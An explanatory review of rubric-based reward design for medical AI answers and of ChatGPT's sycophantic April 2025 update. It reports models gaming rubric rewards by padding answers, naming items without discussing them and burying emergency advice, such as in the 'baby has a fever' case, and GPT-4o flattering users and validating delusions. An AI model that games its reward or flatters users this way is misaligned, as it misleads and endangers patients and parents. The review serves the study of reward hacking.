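Physicians agreed strongly on 34 of the behaviours that HealthBench checks, and a separate version of the test uses only those. For the rest, readers can see how many points each behaviour is worth but not why. *GAPS* (2025), which describes a rival benchmark built from clinical guidelines, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent rationale for ranking one element above another.

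### From a reference answer to a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained models with rubrics similar to those HealthBench uses to test them. They collected about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers. Physicians would have needed a long time to write that many rubrics, so the team had the language model GPT-4o draft them from the reference answers.

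The instructions asked for 7 to 20 criteria per question, each with a label and a numerical weight. The researchers kept the labels but replaced the model's numbers with their own:

| Label | Meaning in the instructions | Model's weight | Researchers' weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | "if missing, the response is invalid" | 5 | 1.0 |
| Important | Strongly affects quality | 3 or 4 | 0.7 |
| Optional | Nice to have | 1 or 2 | 0.3 |
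| Pitfall | A common mistake or omission | −1 or −2 | 0.9 |

The first three weights are close to the model's numbers divided by five. The model could weight a pitfall at most two-fifths as heavily as an essential point, but the researchers raised that to nine-tenths. They also phrased pitfalls positively, so an answer earns 0.9 for avoiding the mistake.

In what Gunjal and colleagues call *explicit aggregation*, a judge model checks each criterion separately and a formula combines the results:

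reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Each w is a weight, and each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is.

One of their published rubrics covers how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table applies the researchers' weights to two invented answers. Answer A uses the formula and states the right dose, but explains nothing. Answer B explains everything well and advises a cautious partial dose, but doesn't specify the amount.

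| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (Essential) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 units (Essential) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first (Important) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation (Important) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values (Important) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Interprets the acidity measurement (Optional) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
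| Warns about correcting too fast (Pitfall) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total | 5.3 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Reward | | 0.38 | 0.81 |

Answer B doesn't give the dose the question asked for, so it is invalid by the definition of "Essential", yet it earns more than twice the reward of answer A. If the model wrote both answers, GRPO would make answers like B more likely.

Even optional criteria can together outweigh an essential one. On a question with one essential criterion and four optional ones, an answer that meets only the essential criterion earns 1.0/2.2 = 0.45, while an answer that meets only the four optional ones earns 1.2/2.2 = 0.55. The drafting model's own numbers wouldn't reliably prevent this, because four optional criteria at 2 points each add up to 8, more than the 5 for the essential one.

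Questions with four optional criteria are unusual in this dataset, where the average rubric has 7.5 criteria and 22% of all criteria are optional. The same problem arises more easily with important criteria, which make up 34%, because two of them together are worth 1.4, more than one essential criterion.

### Letting the judge do the weighing

Gunjal and colleagues also tried *implicit aggregation*, in which the judge model reads the answer with the whole labelled rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, so the researchers don't need to set weights. They instruct the judge to consider all the criteria "holistically" and to give a lower score to an answer that violates several of them. They don't tell it how much an essential point should count, or that missing one makes an answer invalid.

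The people and models that make each decision therefore differ between the systems:

| Decision | HealthBench | Explicit aggregation | Implicit aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to check | Physicians | Drafting model, from a reference answer | Drafting model, from a reference answer |
| Which points matter most | Physicians | Drafting model, through labels | Drafting model, through labels |
| How much each point counts | Physicians | Researchers | Judge model |
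| Whether an answer meets it | Judge model | Judge model | Judge model, within one overall rating |

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. On HealthBench, the model trained this way scored up to 31% higher than one trained on direct ratings from 1 to 10 without a rubric. (This is a relative gain, so a rise from 20% to about 26% would count as 31%.) In a parallel experiment on science questions, the gain was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test. Training with the same four general criteria for every question, such as correctness and concision, did worse than training with rubrics written for each question.

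Gunjal and colleagues say fixed weights may be "brittle" and hard to tune. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared the two approaches on a different model, keeping the wording of the medical criteria the same. The model scored 34.9% on HealthBench after training with one overall rating and 32.1% with a weighted sum. Changing the weights barely changed the score (32.0%). However, all three versions did worse than the untrained model on a separate set of physician-written criteria.

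Some of the HealthBench gains in *Rubrics as Rewards* may also reflect what GPT-4o-mini tends to accept, since it both supplied the rewards during training and graded the finished models.

### Do the criteria have to come from physicians?

To compare human and synthetic rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 HealthBench conversations, which already had criteria written by physicians, and tested the models on 1,000 others. All the rubric versions used implicit aggregation.

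| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric drafted by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric drafted by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best synthetic rubrics produced scores 1.1 points higher than the physicians' rubrics did, a gap too small to show that they are better. Giving the drafting model a reference answer made a larger difference, adding 3.9 points to the synthetic rubrics' scores. A rubric drafted without one was hardly more useful than the reference answer alone. An expert's knowledge can apparently shape the reward through a good answer, even if no expert writes the criteria, but the drafting model then has to infer the expert's priorities from an answer that may not state them.

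In this comparison, the judge weighed the physicians' criteria itself to produce the reward. The researchers used the physicians' points only to test the finished models.

Another experiment casts doubt on how much the labels contributed. A model trained on complete synthetic rubrics scored 37.2%. Removing the labels but keeping the criteria raised the score to 38.8%, while removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Training on the essential criteria alone lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues consider the effects of the labels and pitfalls minimal, and suggest that a drafting model may be bad at predicting which mistakes to warn against. HealthBench may also hide the value of priorities because it adds up points over many criteria, so a model can raise its score by covering more of them without learning which matter most.

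### Keeping essential points essential

Later researchers have tried to make the weights reflect the labels more faithfully. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), all criteria count equally, so a model that names the wrong capital of France can outscore one that answers "Paris" by adding a heading and a friendly closing. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem, because an answer earns credit several times for the same thing.

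Yang and colleagues use a language model to compare criteria two at a time and pick the one that matters more for the question. The model compares each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if the two results agree. They then calculate weights from all the comparisons. They tested this on six collections of paired answers, with one answer in each pair labelled as better. Weights based on importance labels, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, picked the better answer 0.1 to 2.6 percentage points more often than equal weights did. Weights from pairwise comparisons improved on equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 points, though the team adjusted the method's settings for each collection. They warn that in healthcare the model may lack the knowledge to judge which criterion matters more, and suggest adding comparisons made by experts.

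Even with better weights, an answer can make up for missing a major point by meeting several minor ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei paper on answering questions about images, prevents this by setting the whole reward to 0 if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. In the bicarbonate example, answer B would get 0 and answer A would keep its 0.38. As with other conditional rewards, the model gets no guidance when all its answers fail, for example because they all omit the dose.

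*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) lets the weights change during training so that criteria the model often fails count for more. To protect the original priorities, it limits the changes so that a nice-to-have criterion can't outweigh a comparable must-have one. The limit applies only between pairs of criteria, so several nice-to-have criteria together could still outweigh a must-have.

### Priorities that people can read and correct

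Gunjal and colleagues' main argument for rubrics is that people can read them. A reward model trained on preferences gives a score without reasons, and it may learn to favor irrelevant features such as length. A rubric lists what the reward is for, so a physician can correct it without collecting thousands of new comparisons. One who thinks 150 units is the wrong dose can find that line and change it, and one who thinks the warning about overcorrection is essential can change its label.

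Rubrics also made the judges more reliable. Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 answers that clinicians had approved and had a language model write a worse version of each. Judges of every size identified the better answer more often with a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most.

The argument is strongest for explicit aggregation, where anyone can recalculate a reward and see that answer B beat answer A because of its explanations. With implicit aggregation, people can still read the criteria but can't see how the judge traded them off. A physician can see that the judge gave an answer 7 out of 10, but not how much it deducted for the missing dose. Implicit aggregation scored best, even though its priorities are harder to check. Gunjal and colleagues leave the choice to practitioners and suggest that future work could learn the weights or change them during training.

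Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) take up that suggestion in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, a later paper from Scale AI. They point out that a criterion can be very important to people and still be useless for training at a given moment. If all of a model's answers include the call for emergency help, or none of them do, that criterion can't show which answer is better. Their method still judges the model by the weights that people set, but trains it with a second set that favours criteria on which its current answers differ.

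This resembles Booth and colleagues' advice to define a reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help the algorithm learn. In tests with three models, the method beat training with fixed weights in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. The method takes the human weights as given, so it can't correct a rubric in which the optional points add up to more than the essential one.

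## Medical rubrics whose scores rise while answers get worse

In the bicarbonate example, an answer that left out the dose earned 0.81 because it explained everything else. One such answer does little harm, but reinforcement learning makes a model repeat whatever scores well. In two 2026 studies, models trained on medical rubrics earned higher rubric scores while their answers got worse by other measures. The studies disagree about the cause. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point to judges that give credit too easily and rubrics that leave out what matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem mostly to the weighted sum.

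### A judge that gives credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and 19,800 science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated criteria. In each subject, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics but was not used in training. On medical answers from the untrained model, the weak judge matched the panel's majority verdict on 83% of criteria and the stronger judge on 92%.

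Every 25 training steps, the team listed the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the last check. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel judges rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

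By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel rejected about two-thirds of the newly credited criteria. The true share may be higher, because a criterion counted as rejected only if all three judges agreed. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge reached 31.9% and stayed near that score.

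The team sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the mix of types was almost the same.

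Fan and Yoon describe a patient with a stent who wants to know how often to come in for check-ups, and whether the timing is the same everywhere. To meet one criterion, the model has to ask where the patient lives. One answer said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it credit for asking. To measure how often this happens, Fan and Yoon had a language model edit 1,000 answers, deleting everything that met one criterion but leaving general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for that criterion in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%.

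Running three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs only the model in training. They show the model the rubric, have it write ten answers to each question, and calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. As the model learns what the rubric requires, the probabilities with and without the rubric move closer together. In the runs with the weak judge, the probabilities stopped converging partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The training judge's score gave no such warning, because it kept rising almost to the end.

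### A rubric that leaves things out

The stronger judge did not solve the problem. After the medical run with that judge, the panel compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. With the rubric in front of them, the panel judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings, from 1 to 7 and also without the rubric, suggest why:

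| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

In the RubricHub rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind of criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. Answers also nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a rubric author can list the facts an answer should contain but can hardly list every way it might mislead.

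They acknowledge that this evidence is a correlation, and they ran each configuration only once. All their runs used a weighted sum, so they cannot separate the effect of the missing criteria from the effect of the sum. Overall quality fell less on HealthBench questions, by 0.24 points. They note that HealthBench's rubrics give more weight (22.5%) to avoiding faults, but that can't explain the smaller fall, because the same trained model answered both sets of questions and the judges who rated overall quality saw no rubric.

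### "My baby has a fever"

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports on Qwen3-4B, trained on RubricHub's medical questions with a weighted sum as the reward. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded its answers on two measures. *Coverage* is the usual HealthBench score, which uses each conversation's criteria. *Appropriateness* is the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and the training did not use. These criteria cover, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

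Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 (both out of 100, averaged over three training runs). With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Reporting only the usual HealthBench score would have made the results look like an improvement.

One user in the test wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for the case. The first requires an emergency referral that is short and direct enough not to distract the parent from seeking care. The second requires the model either to get the information it needs to judge the urgency or to explain what to do in each likely situation. In another answer, the trained model did not advise calling 911 until 2,165 characters in.

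The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. Judge models that weren't given a rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers. Among the pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer 66% of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna, a model from another company, chose it 94% of the time.

### Equal pay for unequal effort

The study's explanation starts from the average reward under a weighted sum:

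expected reward = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_k p_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Each p is the probability that the model's answer meets a criterion. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria, each worth 0.05. Deciding whether a patient needs emergency care takes clinical judgment, and training might raise the model's chance of getting it right from 50% to 60%. That adds 0.005 to the expected reward. The model can already remind someone to drink water. Raising the chance that it does so from 10% to 90% adds 0.04, eight times as much.

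*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that it is rational for a model that maximises this reward to target easy criteria. Because the criteria scores are added together, a model can miss the most important decision and make up the points elsewhere. The argument is about what the reward favours and does not prove what a training algorithm will do.

Anyone can check before training which changes to an answer the reward favors. Researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed, on a scale of 100. Naming a specific relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. Rewording alone changed the reward by about 1 point, so the last two changes were too small to matter. An answer that dropped its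 key advice but named one more item would have scored higher than the original.

### Testing other causes

The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |
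| Weighted sum, revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Full repair | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only about one point. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this test alone doesn't rule out length as the cause of the poor appropriateness scores. The model trained on one overall rating is better evidence against length as the cause, because its answers averaged 10,700 characters, far longer than the shortened ones, yet scored nearly ten points higher on appropriateness.

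The KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from its starting point, hardly helped at a coefficient of 0.01 and reduced coverage. At 0.04 it restored most of the lost appropriateness, but mainly by keeping the model from changing, which also removed most of the gain in coverage.

The researchers revised the weights: they tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to formatting and duplicates, and penalized unnecessary tests. Appropriateness did not improve. Only 13.5% of the criteria were critical, so the model could still earn a lot from the rest.

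Changing the judge that evaluated the finished models did not remove the effect either. Appropriateness fell from 33.7 to 14.4 when GPT-5.6-luna was the judge, and from 78.0 to 69.8 with a judge from the same family as the one used in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts agreed with physicians' almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect). But Doubao-mini supplied the training reward in every run, so the study did not test whether a better training judge would have prevented some of the damage.

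In the data control, the model learned to imitate RubricHub's example answers through ordinary fine-tuning. It then scored 66.3 on appropriateness, well above its starting point. The data therefore does not make answers worse by itself, although imitating finished answers is very different from searching for reward.

### Groups that count only when complete

Grouping the criteria did help. The study's repair, called ProRubric, sorts a rubric into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. One rubric concerned a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. It had 32 criteria with a total weight of 233, which a language model sorted into four groups:

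| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognizing an emergency | 59 |
| Explaining possible causes | 118 |
| Describing the tests to expect | 36 |
| Communicating clearly | 20 |

The language model also rewrites each group as a short description with a *failure clause*, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. For instance, an answer gets no credit for the emergency group if it presents the situation as not urgent.

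Meeting one criterion now adds little to the expected score unless the model is likely to meet the others in its group. Suppose a group has five criteria, and the model meets each of the first four half the time, independently. Meeting the fifth then earns the group's weight only when the other four are also met, which happens about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). If the model meets each of those four 90% of the time, the figure rises to 66%.

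In the editing test, the repair cut the gain from naming an item from 7.3 points to 2.2. With the repair, an unnecessary test also lowered the score by 5.8 points, mainly because of the failure clauses. After training with the repair, appropriateness was 36.8, recovering 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost under the weighted sum. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 points. The model trained with the repair answered the message about the baby's fever in 5,277 characters and met both criteria.

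A version that allowed partial credit within groups scored 36.3, about the same as the strict version, so the all-or-nothing rule was not essential. In all the successful versions, no criterion earns points on its own. Putting the whole rubric into a single group gave 36.9, but in about two-thirds of the sets of answers that GRPO compares, every answer got the same reward, so the model could learn nothing from those sets. Coverage was also lower than with several groups, at 33.5.

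The repaired model remained 17 points below the untrained one on appropriateness. The repaired reward still adds the groups' scores together, so success in one group can compensate for failure in another. The model's answers still averaged 9,800 characters. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the repaired model to the untrained one, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80% of decided pairs. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 to the repair raised appropriateness to 48.0 with coverage at 30.5, a much better balance than the weighted sum reached with the same penalty.

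### Missing criteria or additive scoring?

The strongest evidence against the weighted sum is that grouping the criteria without changing their wording raised appropriateness by 8.9 points. Mahmoud and colleagues have no comparable experiment for missing criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests another remedy in an appendix. The researchers added a single criterion to every rubric, asking that the answer address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. They kept the weighted sum and gave the new criterion as much weight as an average group. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as large a gain as grouping achieved, and coverage rose slightly. With both grouping and the new criterion, appropriateness reached 43.1, so each remedy corrected something the other had missed.

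The study gives this result less weight because the added criterion measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' test. The training judge also applied the criterion crudely, mostly penalizing added detail and rarely detecting missing key sentences. These are fair reasons to leave the criterion out of the repair, but they do not show that the original rubrics were complete. The gain is what one would expect if Mahmoud and colleagues were right about missing criteria.

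The other evidence for the weighted sum is harder to interpret. A judge that gives one overall rating can mark down a rambling answer even if no criterion mentions rambling, so this method may fill gaps in the rubric as well as change how the criteria combine. The failure clauses also add conditions that the original criteria did not state, and removing these clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points.

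Padding raises an answer's score when it gains more points than it loses. Grouping reduces the gain, and a criterion for relevance increases the loss. A more accurate judge should also reduce the gain, because it gives less credit for vague mentions. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, overall quality fell by 2.26 points on the seven-point scale with the weak training judge and by 0.95 with the stronger one. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

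### Subjects where the effect is weaker

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also measured appropriateness in four subjects with the same four general criteria, such as avoiding repetition and answering the main request first. These scores are not comparable with the physicians' criteria:

| Subject | Before training | Change with weighted sum | Change with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
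| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Naming an item without discussing it earned 7.3 points in medicine but only 2.4 in dialogue, 1.3 in writing and none in science. Many science criteria ask for a derivation, which a model can't supply by mentioning it. Correct but unrequested material still earned points in every subject, and the researchers attribute the fall in science to this. Grouping the science criteria word for word recovered little, so the rewriting mattered there too. The researchers could not explain why writing improved. They also could not separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric, since the science rubrics had 7.5 criteria per question and the others about 30.

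Whether the science answers got worse depends on the reader. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's science answers in 262 of 300 comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 90% of decided pairs. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused. On ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions that rewards broad coverage, the weighted sum scored slightly higher than the repair (62.9 against 61.1). The extra material may be part of the task for someone who wants a thorough survey of a field, but not for a parent with a feverish baby.

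### Removing criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make easy points a less dependable source of reward. At each training step, they remove a random share of a rubric's criteria from the reward, keeping at least three. They score all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

Suppose one answer beats the others by 10 points on a single criterion, and another beats them by 1 point on each of ten criteria. If dropout gives each criterion an even chance of removal, both leads average 5 points. But the first lead is 10 half the time and 0 the other half, while the second usually stays between 3 and 7. Dropout therefore makes the signal noisier for answers that rely on one criterion. A high score on one criterion can still offset a low score on another, because the scores on the remaining criteria are still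 added together.

The team trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check the results on separate tests. In medicine, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores late in training, from steps 400 to 600:

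| Subject and model size | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline. In medicine, the best scores reached during training were nearly the same with and without it, so an engineer who could use the stronger judge might do about as well by stopping training early. The 8-billion-parameter medical model scored 27.7% with 60% of the criteria removed, slightly worse than with none removed.

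The medical gains are also uncertain. The team repeated only one of the dropout settings in the table, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout, and the second run scored 23.1% instead of 26.2%, no better than training without dropout. The larger gains in science are harder to attribute to chance, though each comes from a single run.

Rubrics often state the same requirement several times. One rubric that Yang and colleagues reproduce has four criteria about the name of a childhood elbow injury and the age at which it is most common. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. The team therefore tried removing similar criteria together, which raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain comes from the setting with repeated runs, and averaging both runs of each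 method reduces it to about 0.9.

Yang and colleagues also tested the method from Tyagi and colleagues that gives more weight to criteria on which a model's current answers differ. A slightly simplified version scored 27.0% in medicine, below the 28.2% for unchanged rubrics. Yang and colleagues suggest that the method concentrates training on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

### Requiring evidence in the answer

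Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, changes how the judge gives credit. For each criterion, the judge gives three scores between 0 and 1, for whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the credit. If the judge gives the stent answer 0.9 for satisfying the criterion but 0 for containing a question about where the patient lives, the credit is 0.

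The method also pairs each question with a version that changes one fact, such as the patient's age, so that an answer has to respond to the facts of the case. Between stages of training, it adjusts the weights and rewrites unclear criteria. A rewritten criterion has to agree better with a panel of reference judges and keep its original meaning.

On HealthBench-Hard's accuracy criteria, Qwen3-4B scored 8.8% without training, 10.6% after ordinary GRPO and 13.0% with MetaRubric. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, reached 13.3% without MetaRubric's changes. On PubMedQA, which asks yes, no or maybe questions about medical research and needs no rubric for marking, MetaRubric reached 78.4%, compared with 72.4% for GRPO and 76.6% for Dr. GRPO. Removing MetaRubric's evidence checks lowered its HealthBench-Hard score by 1.2 points, and freezing its criteria and weights lowered it by 3.2.

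Fan and Yoon then trained a fresh model on the finished rubric. It scored 9.0%, recovering only 5% of MetaRubric's gain over the untrained model and falling short of ordinary GRPO with the original rubric. On a dental X-ray test, the finished rubric recovered 20.7% of the gain. They suggest that the rubric changes helped by matching the errors the model was making at the time, though they ran each setting only once. A team that adopted the finished rubric would therefore get little of the benefit unless it kept revising the criteria as its own model learned.

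## ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear *sycophancy*. OpenAI had added users' ratings to the model's training reward and also relied on users' reactions when deciding to release the update.

OpenAI gave its fullest account of the update on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the model's previous version, which took about 24 hours.

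After the update, GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more serious reports. One user said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

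### A reward for being liked

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, based on whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the Model Spec, OpenAI had already instructed its models not to be sycophantic, so it had stated in writing that pleasing the user was not the task.

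The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. It also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

A constructed example shows how this could happen. Suppose someone asks whether to put their savings into the cereal café. A candid answer explains why the business would probably fail, while a flattering one praises the idea. The primary signal scores the candid answer at 0.8 and the flattering one at 0.5. User approval is 0.5 for the candid answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. The training reward is:

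reward = primary score + w × user approval

All the numbers here are illustrative, since OpenAI has not published the real ones.

| Change to training | Candid | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| None (w = 0) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| User approval added, w = 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| User approval added, w = 1 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| Memory added, w = 0 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Both added, w = 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.10 |

The flattering answer earns more once w exceeds 0.75. The primary signal keeps its weight of 1 throughout and still scores the candid answer 0.3 higher, but that lead no longer decides the result. (If the training method rescales rewards, the actual influence of user approval could also differ from its written weight.)

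The last two rows show how changes that pass tests separately can fail when combined. Suppose memory lets the model mention the user's earlier projects, which makes the flattering answer look more helpful and raises its primary score to 0.65. This cuts the candid answer's lead of 0.3 by 0.15. Adding user approval at a weight of 0.5 cuts the lead by 0.2. The candid answer stays ahead after either change alone, but the two together cut its lead by 0.35, so the flattering answer wins. OpenAI says it often tests small adjustments independently before combining them, and that each of the April changes had looked beneficial individually.

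OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) later found a broad effect in tests of 14 models, using prompts designed to draw out inappropriate agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the prompt raised the rate of such agreement by about seven percentage points.

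### The decision to launch

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests that mostly concern malicious users. Experienced staff also talk to the model, which the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI runs *A/B tests*, which give the new model to a small share of users and compare their reactions with those of users of the old one.

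The automated tests of the April update generally looked good, and the users in the A/B tests seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees, report that users preferred the answers of this version, known internally as HH, to those of the other candidates and were more likely to come back daily. But some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, so these testers had no score to weigh against the favourable results. OpenAI released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

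The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users. Three employees told them the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

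In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) finds the decision understandable because researchers and engineers are used to trusting measurements over gut feelings. He adds that with so many measurements available, they can easily give too little weight to what they haven't measured.

The favourable measurements were also less independent of the new reward than they looked. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage, and the new reward had trained the model to earn the same kind of thumbs ratings. In the constructed example, user approval rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when the model switches from candour to flattery, so an A/B test would show a large improvement.

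A test with real users can still catch some failures. If the training had raised only a program's prediction of what users like, real users might not have responded favorably. Their approval showed that the model had learned to please people, but not whether this had made its answers more useful.

### What users know

Users know things that designers and paid annotators don't, such as whether the code ran on their computer, whether a draft email sounds like them, and whether advice suits their circumstances. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, argues that expert annotators follow guidelines that may not reflect everyday users' priorities. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Lambert is more suspicious of the thumbs-up and has long wondered who regularly clicks it.

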